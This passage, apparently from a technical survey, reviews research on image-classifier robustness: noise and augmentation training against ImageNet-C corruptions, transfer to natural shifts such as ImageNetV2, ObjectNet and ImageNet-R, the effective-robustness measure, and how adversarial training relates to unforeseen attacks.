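| JPEG compression | 53 → 62 | 66 → 70 |
| Defocus blur | 39 → 47 | 50 → 53 |
| Zoom blur | 36 → 42 | 37 → 37 |
| Frost | 38 → 44 | – |
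| Elastic distortion | 45 → 50 | 56 → 60 |
| Motion blur | 39 → 43 | – |
| Snow | 33 → 35 | – |
| Brightness | 68 → 68 | 70 → 67 |
| Contrast | 39 → 39 | 44 → 36 |
| Fog | 46 → 44 | 57 → 47 |

The absolute scores in the two columns are not comparable, because Rusak and colleagues tested on the benchmark's compressed files and Yin and colleagues applied the damage directly. But the gains fall in a similar order. The results differ mainly on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues' network lost 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast, while Rusak and colleagues' lost 2 on fog and none on contrast. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, which may have prevented most of the harm, though the training also differed in other ways.

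The losses were worse on the small images of CIFAR-10. In Yin and colleagues' tests, noise training lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 71.9% in fog and from 82.3% to 57.0% under changed contrast. It also raised accuracy from 67.7% to 92.3% on shot noise and from 73.2% to 89.8% on pixelation.

Frequency is not all that matters, since training on low-frequency noise can make a classifier less accurate in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. Its accuracy on foggy test images fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lightest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the thickest. They suspect that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because photographs contain little high-frequency content, but needs the low ones. The noise also may not look like fog, which washes out the picture behind it.

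Training on a variety of image transformations worked better on average than training on noise. AutoAugment uses a learned mixture of transformations, which its designers had tuned only for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because both appear in the test. It still averaged 86.1% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, compared with 82.9% for noise training and 77.3% for ordinary training. Its accuracy was 94.6% in fog and 95.3% under changed contrast, but 70.7% on pixelation, which was lower than with ordinary training.

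Yin and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on all but one of the corruptions they could apply, then tested them on the omitted one. Accuracy on impulse noise rose from 54.3% to 90.2%, a much larger gain than Geirhos and colleagues had found on an omitted noise. But the training set still contained two other kinds of noise, and the damage was milder. On fog, the same procedure raised accuracy only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

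### When the training images resemble the test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied the overlap between training augmentations and test corruptions in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They first trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on images made by overlaying copies altered with one basic operation, and tested them all on motion blur, which was not one of the operations. Networks trained on shifts, shears or rotations did clearly better than one trained on clean images, while colour changes brought no benefit. Overlaid shifted copies look much like motion blur, so the training images effectively included blur even though it was not a listed augmentation.

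To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained without the augmentations under study. They described each transformation t by the average change it makes to the values h(x) in the network's last hidden layer:

f(t) = E[ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average position to the nearest augmentation a in a large random sample, here 100,000:

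d = min_a ‖ f(a) − E[f(c)] ‖, with c drawn from the corruption

A few training examples similar to a type of damage are enough to keep a network's errors on it low. When networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero. This is the reason for measuring similarity by the nearest training sample rather than the average.

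They then trained networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. The closer a combination came to a corruption, the lower the network's error on that corruption tended to be, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. The measure of closeness predicted error poorly for brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between ordinary pictures.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on damage that looks different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including sparkles, checkerboards that hide parts of the picture, and ripples like light through water. They picked the ten least like ImageNet-C by their feature-based measure, and set the severities so that a network with standard training made about as many errors on these ten as on ImageNet-C. They finalized the selection before looking at the results for any augmentation scheme.

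Every scheme had a higher error on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. The last column below, calculated from the published errors, shows each scheme's improvement over standard training on the new corruptions as a share of its improvement on ImageNet-C.

| Training scheme | Change to the training images | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Share of gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
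| Standard | no special change | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | learned mixture of transformations | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | blend of several altered copies | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | distortion by an altered image-to-image network | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | both of these | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |
| ANT | noise from a generator trained to mislead the classifier | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
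| Stylized-ImageNet | textures replaced by those of paintings | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | Gaussian noise in a square patch | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |

Patch Gaussian is the closest of these to plain noise training, and only about an eighth of its gain remained. ANT, which is Rusak and colleagues' own improvement on Gaussian noise, did better. The version in the table produces noise in which neighbouring pixels are related, and Rusak and colleagues had found that this helped with snow. (The ANT and DeepAugment networks came ready-made with different training settings, so their comparison with standard training is rougher.)

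Even the small gain for Patch Gaussian depended on which corruptions were tested. One of the new corruptions, blue-noise sampling, scatters dark pixels over the picture, much as impulse noise scatters bright ones. Without this corruption and the checkerboard, the error was 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.4% for standard training. AugMix still had an advantage, at 54.3%. On the CIFAR-10 version of the new set, Patch Gaussian raised the error under chromatic aberration, a colour fringing caused by lenses, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

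The new corruptions do not seem harder in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five other networks that get their robustness mainly from architecture, more data or other training methods. Three made fewer errors on the new set than on ImageNet-C, and the error rates of the other two rose by at most 1.1 points. Resemblance to the original corruptions doesn't explain every result, however. Stylized-ImageNet lost two-thirds of its gain even though its repainted pictures look unlike any of them.

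The broad schemes kept more than half of their gains. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding many augmentations unlike the damage did little harm as long as one similar to it was present. An engineer who cannot predict the damage therefore has good reason to train on many different transformations rather than add more noise of the same kind, which is a much weaker precaution.

Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the corruptions into training, validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for validation: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation. Mintun and colleagues consider these too similar to the 15 main corruptions to be of much use.

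### Corruption training in 2025 and 2026

Data augmentation is still a dominant approach to this problem, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Some researchers now report results on both sets of corruptions. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) does so for many training schemes. Two of the schemes differ only in whether the training images contain patches of random noise, so comparing them isolates the effect of noise. The researchers excluded every kind of noise that appears in the tests.

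On CIFAR-10, adding noise raised accuracy by about 12 points on the original corruptions and 3 on the dissimilar ones. On CIFAR-100, the gains were about 14 and 4 points. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures from ImageNet, both gains were only about 1 point. The two CIFAR results agree well with Mintun and colleagues' finding and suggest that leaving the exact test noises out of training does not remove the overlap.

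Siedel and colleagues' own method starts with a million extra training pictures from an image generator. It then replaces the textures of some real and generated pictures with those of paintings, so the network has to rely more on shapes. It also applies TrivialAugment, which picks standard transformations at random. The table gives accuracy on Tiny ImageNet.

| Training on Tiny ImageNet | Clean images | Original corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
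|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| TrivialAugment | 68.0% | 39.6% | 37.4% |
| Generated pictures only added | 73.4% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
| Full method | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

The generated pictures alone raised accuracy by about 9 points on both the original and the dissimilar corruptions. They contain no deliberate damage, so they didn't resemble one set more than the other, and the network became a better classifier in general. TrivialAugment raised accuracy by 15 points on the original corruptions and 6 on the dissimilar ones. The full method gained the most on both sets, but its advantage was still larger on the original one. These results are the best of three runs, so differences of a point mean little. With longer training, the full method reached 93.5% on the original CIFAR-10 corruptions and 88.4% on the dissimilar ones.

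Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, tried to transfer robustness from one network to another. They trained a "teacher" network on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, then trained a "student" on clean images from a different dataset while pushing its internal representations towards the teacher's structure. On four other corruptions, a CIFAR-100 student with a CIFAR-10 teacher achieved 32.6% of the attainable gain, and a Tiny ImageNet student achieved 16.2%.

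That is a substantial amount for a student that was never trained on damaged images. But the four test corruptions are the extra ones that Mintun and colleagues considered too similar to the main set, and two of them, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, clearly resemble corruptions the teacher was trained on. The shares are therefore little evidence of how well the student handles unfamiliar damage.

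Vision transformers have the same problem. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned copies of a transformer on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each copy with one strength of Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur. The copies improved on new images with the same kind of damage, but noise training had almost no effect on accuracy under blur, and vice versa. Rusak and colleagues' network had gained 8 points on defocus blur, so even this fairly reliable benefit of noise training seems to depend on the network and the training recipe.

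Large-scale pretraining may do more than either. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) describes it as a source of robustness in its own right, and Siedel and colleagues' results fit this. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored 54.6% on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures without special augmentation, while their full method reached 48.0% with a smaller network trained from scratch. The comparison favours the transformer because Tiny ImageNet's pictures come from ImageNet. Training the transformer with TrivialAugment, noise and randomly erased patches added another 3.1 points on the original corruptions and 1.6 on the dissimilar ones.

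Some researchers now report separate results for models trained without the kinds of damage used in the test. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tests how well systems that look for faulty objects in photographs handle changes in zoom and brightness. The full training recipe included both changes, over the same ranges as the test, so the researchers trained a second version without them. They based their conclusions about robustness on that version, although the full recipe gave better results on clean images. The second version was still trained with blur and noise, which the researchers acknowledge may account for some of its robustness.

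## Do gains on artificial corruptions carry over to new photographs?

Gains on artificial corruptions carry over to some kinds of new images but not to others. Networks trained on altered images have done better on artistic pictures, blurry photographs and frames from online videos. They have gained little on scenes from a different country, and have done little better on ordinary new photographs than their accuracy on the old ones would predict. Training with plain noise helped much less on artistic pictures than training with more varied alterations.

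### How researchers collect new test images

A *natural shift* is one found by collecting new real data rather than altering existing data with a program. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to introduce as little shift as possible. They built ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new photographs, by repeating the procedure behind the original ImageNet test set, with the same photo-sharing site, uploads from a similar period and the same instructions for paid labellers. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set than on the old one. The ranking of models hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that researchers had merely tuned their models to the old test images. Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder, because accuracy returned almost exactly to its old level when they kept only the easiest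 candidate images.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead wanted a large shift. For *ObjectNet*, they collected pictures with random backgrounds, object rotations and viewpoints, so that a model could not use an object's usual setting as a clue. *ObjectNet* reports a 40–45% drop in performance compared with other benchmarks.

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. They searched mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid workers to remove wrong results, and had graduate students check the rest. ImageNet's annotators were told to exclude paintings and drawings, so a network trained on ImageNet has seen few pictures like these.

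Neighbouring video frames provide smaller changes. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues took one "anchor" frame from each video and up to ten frames on either side of it, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four reviewers removed neighbouring frames that looked different from the anchor, which left 3,139 anchors with about 20 near-identical neighbours each. The test measures accuracy on the anchors alone, then measures it again, counting a model as correct only if it classifies every frame in the group correctly.

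### Correcting for clean accuracy

A model that is more accurate on the old test set is usually more accurate on new photographs too. If a training method raises both scores, the second gain may be no more than any better classifier would have achieved. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore start with ordinary models and fit a line β that predicts accuracy after the shift (acc₂) from accuracy on the standard test (acc₁). The *effective robustness* of a model f is its distance above that line:

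ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, because it may have lost so much clean accuracy that it does worse everywhere. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the plain change in shifted accuracy when a method turns model f into model f′:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

A method is useful only if both numbers are positive. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' line is β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2, with accuracies in percent. The table applies it to three models with invented scores.

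| Model | Standard test | ImageNetV2 | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Method A | 80.0 | 69.0 | 68.6 | +0.4 | +4.8 |
| Method B | 72.0 | 62.0 | 59.7 | +2.3 | −2.2 |

Method A seems to make the model much more robust, but nearly all of its 4.8-point gain comes from being a better classifier. Method B resists the shift better than its clean accuracy predicts, yet anyone who adopted it would make more mistakes on both sets. The size of the drop is no better as a guide. It shrinks from 11.8 points to 11.0 under method A, mostly because the line is steeper than 1. (Taori and colleagues fit their line after converting each accuracy p to log(p/(1 − p)), so their values differ slightly from a straight-line calculation.)

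Correcting for clean accuracy can overturn a conclusion. Gu and colleagues had reported a correlation near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues attribute much of it to clean accuracy, which raises both scores, and found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 on their own video tests. One of their networks, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost 1 point of accuracy under such changes, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. On video frames, however, it lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

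### A comparison of 204 networks

Taori and colleagues ran 204 existing ImageNet networks under 213 test conditions. They list 78 standard networks, 86 with some robustness method and 30 trained on much more data, which add up to 194 rather than 204. The robustness methods included adversarial training, special augmentation and architecture changes. The natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, the video tests and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 had misclassified.

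Among the standard networks, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most of the non-standard networks fell close to the same trend line. For the non-standard networks, the correlation between robustness to corruptions and effective robustness was 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and about zero on ObjectNet. It was higher on the anchor frames of the two video datasets, at 0.61 and 0.52.

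Results on noise were especially poor predictors of robustness on ImageNetV2, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.08 for Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The correlation for brightness was higher, reaching 0.56 on the benchmark's published files. But a network trained on images with altered brightness was no more robust on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary one, so training on a corruption may not help even when results on that corruption predict robustness.

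The table shows some of the individual networks. The third column averages accuracy over all the corruptions in the study.

| Network and training | Standard test | Corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 42.1% | −0.4 |
| ResNet-50, Gaussian noise | 73.0% | 45.6% | +0.2 |
| ResNet-50, noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7% | 51.8% | +0.1 |
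| ResNet-50, DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.1 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.2% | 53.5% | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, 1 billion Instagram images | 85.4% | 65.5% | +1.3 |

Training with noise appears to add 0.6 points of effective robustness, but this may be chance, since several ordinary ResNet-50s in the same collection range from −0.8 to +0.3. The noise-trained network also lost 3.2 points on the standard test. With a slope of 1.11, that loss corresponds to a drop of about 3.5 points on ImageNetV2. Even with the 0.6-point gain, the network is roughly 3 points worse on new photographs than the ordinary one. Keeping half of each batch clean, as Rusak and colleagues did, might have avoided most of the loss on the standard test.

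DeepAugment with AugMix is a fairer test of whether corruption robustness carries over, because it barely lowers clean accuracy. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 16 points and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by about 0.3, which is again within the range of ordinary networks.

More training data helped in some cases. The largest gain in the table comes from a network trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000. Training on 300 million Google images produced no effective robustness. The most accurate network, also trained with Google's images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. Taori and colleagues tested whether quantity mattered by training networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet and on subsets with fewer classes. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness stayed the same. They suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may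 matter more, though these experiments used no dataset larger than ImageNet.

The YouTube anchor frames were an exception to the poor results for noise. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on these frames by 4.0 points, with an effective robustness of 3.6. Training on JPEG compression raised accuracy by 6.3 points, with an effective robustness of 5.4. Online videos are heavily compressed, so these networks may have been trained on similar damage. Compression can't fully explain the results, since training on greyscale images gave the highest effective robustness of the ResNet-50 augmentations on these frames (6.9), and the line for ordinary models fits this set less well than the others.

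The gain did not extend to small changes between neighbouring frames. In Shankar and colleagues' tests on YouTube videos, training on noise or another single corruption raised accuracy on anchor frames from 57.0% to 62.3%, but accuracy on the worst frame of each group rose only from 43.8% to 45.7%. The gap between the two scores therefore grew. (Adversarial training did narrow it, usually at the price of lower accuracy.)

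### Where augmentation helped

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly to dispute a conclusion in an early version of Taori and colleagues' study, that augmentation does not significantly improve robustness to natural shifts. They used ImageNet-R as a counterexample. They also collected pictures of storefronts from Google StreetView, trained networks to recognise the type of business in pictures from North America, and tested them on pictures from France. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks.

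| Training | Ordinary photographs | Artistic renditions | North American storefronts | French storefronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Textures replaced by those of artworks | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | – | – |

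Varied augmentation helped with the renditions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on them by 10.7 points without training on any deliberately collected artwork, and the error on ordinary photographs hardly changed. Speckle noise, which multiplies each pixel by a random factor near 1, lowered the rendition error by 1.8 points, close to the 1.4-point gain that Wiemann and colleagues got on ImageNet-R from impulse noise.

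On the French storefronts, no method made much difference. AugMix lowered the error by 1.3 points there and by about half as much in North America. The other three methods raised it slightly in both places.

Hendrycks and colleagues also searched Flickr for photographs that people had described as blurry and collected 1,000 of them. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. This is good evidence that artificial blur can stand in for real blur, but it tells us nothing about changes unrelated to blur.

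Their clothing photographs gave another negative result. The networks had to identify garments after a change in object size, camera viewpoint, zoom or how much of the garment was hidden. Speckle noise raised the average score from 55.1 to 55.8, but the score on unshifted photographs rose more, from 77.6 to 78.9. When much of the garment was hidden, noise lowered the score slightly, from 41.2 to 40.8.

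Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R to their own comparison and confirmed the main result. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 on ImageNet-R, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. Among networks that used robustness methods other than adversarial training, robustness to corruptions correlated strongly with robustness on ImageNet-R (0.76). The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about how much to conclude from any one natural shift.

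### What the improved shifts have in common

The shifts on which performance improved mostly change the surface of an image. Painting a dog changes its textures and blurring a photograph of it removes fine detail, but both preserve the dog's outline and parts. The augmentations also disturb textures and details, which encourages a network trained on them to rely on larger shapes. This agrees with the ImageNet-C results, where training also helped most when it resembled the test corruptions in some way.

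French storefronts differ from Mexican ones in architecture and design, and distorting the pixels in a photograph of a Mexican pharmacy will not make it look like a typical French one. A network that has learned to rely on the larger shapes in such photographs may have learned shapes that don't help it recognize French storefronts. ObjectNet poses a similar difficulty, because an object seen from behind or upside down can have an unfamiliar outline. Hendrycks and colleagues leave open whether augmentation mainly corrects a reliance on texture, or whether existing augmentations are not varied enough to cover changes such as architecture. The second possibility leaves more room for better augmentations to help, but covering architecture would presumably require some knowledge of how buildings differ.

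Some of the negative results are less informative than others. An older camera raised the storefront error only from 27.2% to 28.6%, which left little for any method to fix. ImageNetV2 is also an awkward test because nobody deliberately changed an attribute that a training method could imitate. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that only 3.6 points of the accuracy drop remain after correcting a statistical bias in how the images were selected. A method's failure on ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in real fog. The drop still reflects how the networks behave, since people are about equally accurate on the old and new sets.

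### Rankings depend on strength and on the measure

Most natural test sets contain a change at whatever strength the collected pictures happen to have. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used an image generator to vary the strength gradually. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts, they trained a small set of extra weights that push the generator towards, say, a snowy version of that class. If θ stands for the generator's own weights, the altered weights are

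θ* = θ + s·θ_shift

where θ_shift is the learned change and s sets its strength. Switching the change on only for the last three-quarters of the generation steps keeps the layout of the picture roughly the same. The shifts comprise eight artistic styles and six kinds of weather or airborne dirt. An automatic filter removes pictures in which the object has turned into something else, and in a check with human viewers about 1% of the remaining pictures still had this fault.

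Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The models they compared by architecture ranked in the same order at every strength of the cartoon style, but their order changed considerably with the strength of the painting style. A standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy when the painting style was weak but did worse than the others when it was strong. A test at one strength could therefore favour a model that is the wrong choice at another.

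They also recorded the strength at which a classifier first misclassified each picture, which shows differences that an average over all strengths would hide. Snow caused failures gradually, while many failures in the cartoon style came suddenly at a strength of about 1.5, possibly because the networks began to label the pictures "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

The study compared architectures, model sizes and kinds of pretraining, so it doesn't directly measure how much noise training helps. Its generated images also have the generator's biases. A classifier did better on the generated images of bad weather than on real photographs of it. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this partly to other problems in the real photographs, such as poor image quality.

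Rankings can also differ between natural shifts and corruptions. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) compared three ways of training a small vision transformer on 100 ImageNet classes. One network started from random weights. Another started from the weights of a pretrained "teacher" and was fine-tuned (trained further). The third started from random weights but learned to copy the teacher's attention maps, which determine how much each part of the image draws on every other part.

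Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on clean images, a different definition from Taori and colleagues'. Averaged over four natural shifts, the ratio was about 0.42 for training from scratch and 0.49 for both fine-tuning and attention copying once training was complete, with fine-tuning slightly ahead. On ImageNet-C, fine-tuning was still highest at 0.755, but training from scratch (0.722) scored higher than attention copying (0.707 to 0.712).

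The reversal rests on only five networks: one fine-tuned, one trained from scratch and three that copied attention. It also depends on dividing accuracy on ImageNet-C by clean accuracy. Multiplying the ratio by clean accuracy gives a raw accuracy of about 61% for the network trained from scratch and 62% to 63% for those that copied attention, the same order as on the natural shifts. The network trained from scratch has the better ratio only because it was less accurate on clean images.

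The length of training also mattered. One attention-copying run stopped early because its clean accuracy seemed to have levelled off. When Ponnock repeated the run to the end of its schedule, the ratio rose from 0.437 to 0.490 on the natural shifts and from 0.645 to 0.707 on ImageNet-C. These increases are larger than many of the differences between training methods discussed above.

### When the training data already contain the damage

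Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on web images on unfamiliar damage, because the web is full of blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. They easily found examples in LAION-400M, a dataset of web images. They also measured the distance between datasets with a standard score based on image features. ImageNet-C was much closer to LAION (about 40) than their own new test images were (about 70).

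The same objection applies to natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining a large network on a billion Instagram pictures cut its error on artistic renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%. Instagram has many artistic renditions, so the network had probably trained on pictures much like those in the test. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet, with about ten times the usual labelled data, lowered its error only from 63.9% to 62.8%. The two experiments used different networks, but they suggest that the kind of picture mattered more than the number of pictures.

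If a classifier only needs to work in fog, it doesn't matter whether it learned from real foggy pictures or became robust in some more general way. It does matter when the type of corruption can't be predicted, because a model that does well on familiar blur may have no protection against a kind of corruption it wasn't trained on.

Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that should be rare on the web. Some hide or replace parts of the image, for example by covering it with stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures. Others break it into shifted strips or vertical lines, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The researchers had 58 vision models sort the pictures into 16 broad classes and compared the results with those of 19 people. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off among the better models, but scores on the new set still varied widely.

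The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, and did much better on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of real progress with unexpected inputs. They also think the models probably use the background, which would help when stickers cover the object. A model that recognises a boat from the water around it might do well on these distortions and badly on ObjectNet, where the background is random.

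Li and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models that accept text and images, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a sample of the pictures, and report that the set was challenging for these models too. Both models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. Newer models may also have been trained on the distortions, since the test set is public.

To check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer trained on two billion web images and fine-tuned it on the six distortions. Its average accuracy on them rose from 57% (B in the three-model comparison) to 88% (T), while its accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. After training on two billion varied pictures, the network could still gain about 30 points by training on the specific distortions it would be tested on.

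## Does training against worst-case small changes protect against unforeseen ones?

Adversarial training protects image classifiers from some changes they never trained on, mainly other changes to fine detail. It protects them much less from changes to an object's shape or surroundings, and can make them more vulnerable to those changes. It also usually lowers accuracy on clean images, often by 10 to 20 percentage points.

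### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training lowers a model's loss under the most harmful permitted change to each image:

min over f of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_train

The inner maximum is a search for the change δ that most misleads the current model, and the outer minimum trains the model to give the right answer despite that change. The size of a change, ‖δ‖, depends on the choice of norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An L∞ limit therefore allows a slight change to every pixel, while an L1 limit allows a large change to a few pixels.

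Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so engineers approximate it with *projected gradient descent*. With an L∞ limit, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take an image with its correct label, and choose a random starting δ inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
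4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat the last three operations several times.
6. Update the model's weights to lower the loss on the resulting image, keeping the original label.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) limits each pixel's change to 8 and moves it by 2 per step, on the standard brightness scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel starts at 100 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and then stops. A ten-step search needs ten extra gradient computations for every weight update, which is why adversarial training takes so much computation.

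### Why a norm ball is still generic

The engineer chooses only a norm and a radius, which define a ball of allowed changes that could be used for either X-rays or street scenes. Turning an object slightly can change the pixels along its edges by far more than a radius of 8 intensity levels allows, so even a small turn usually falls outside the ball.

How hard it is to resist changes inside the ball also depends on how the pixels encode the picture. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, rounded every pixel of the MNIST handwritten digits to black or white, which hardly changes how they look to a person. A training method with provable guarantees could then guarantee an error rate under attack of at most 3.0%, compared with 37.7% on the original digits.

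Ding and colleagues also give a theoretical example of two tasks that are equally easy without an adversary. Both use images of 3,072 random pixel values, and the adversary can change each value by up to 8/255. If the right label depends on whether one particular pixel is brighter than mid-grey, the adversary can change a perfect classifier's answer on about 6% of images. If the label depends on the average brightness instead, their formula puts that share at 91% or more, because the average of so many random pixels is nearly always close to mid-grey.

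Each model in these experiments was trained and tested on the same version of the data, so the experiments do not measure transfer. But they show that an estimate of adversarial robustness may not hold after a harmless change to the images. On CIFAR-10, even the gamma setting, which controls how brightness is encoded, affected how robust adversarial training made the models.

### Protection against other norms

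A model can resist one kind of small change because it relies on features that another kind easily destroys. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple task with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature usually equals the label, which is +1 or −1. Each of the d weak features has a mean of α/√d times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

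Suppose d is 10,000 and α is 2. Each weak feature then has a mean of 0.02, so it is almost useless by itself, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7% of the time. An L∞ adversary can subtract 0.04 from every weak feature of a positive example, which moves the average sum from 200 to −200, but it can barely change the strong feature. An L1 adversary with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature, but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. Relying on the strong feature therefore protects against the L∞ adversary, and relying on the weak ones protects against the L1 adversary.

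Tramèr and Boneh prove that for these two budgets no classifier, even one that combines the features, can have an average error across the two attacks below the 50% expected from guessing. They prove a similar, slightly weaker result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts of the image.

Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on real images against several kinds of attack at once, using either all the resulting images or only the most harmful one. Error rates were usually 5 to 10 percentage points higher than with training against each kind separately. The worst result was on MNIST, where a network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks got only 52% right under attacks that do not use gradients. It had seemed more robust during training because its gradients no longer guided attacks to its remaining errors.

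Training on every kind of attack separately may not protect against combinations of them. A linear classifier that is robust to attacks in two norms is also robust to any blend of them within a shared budget, and the CIFAR-10 networks behaved in much the same way. But a blend of L∞ noise and a small rotation was more harmful than either alone.

### Unforeseen attacks on ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet-UA tests classifiers on attacks that the classifiers' designers were not supposed to train on. Each attack takes a type of damage, such as snow, and searches for its most harmful version. The original study, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), found that light snowfall with carefully chosen flakes misled classifiers more than heavy random snow.

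The evaluation used 100 ImageNet classes and six held-out attacks: L1 changes, local warping, fog, snow, striped noise and changes to the JPEG encoding. For each attack, a model's score was its accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training on that attack. A score of 100 means the model did as well as one trained on the test attack, which serves much the same purpose as T in the three-model comparison.

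An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 14.0 on the six attacks. The best network trained on L∞ attacks averaged 42.3, and the best one trained on L2 attacks averaged 50.7. L∞ training therefore achieved about 33% of the attainable gain over the ordinary network, and L2 training achieved about 43%. This is substantial transfer, although one of the six attacks is itself a norm-limited pixel change.

Training against stronger attacks did not always give better protection against other kinds. When Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ limit from 4 to 16, the score on L∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average on the held-out attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. A network trained on L2 attacks seemed to resist mild warping, but this protection disappeared under stronger warping.

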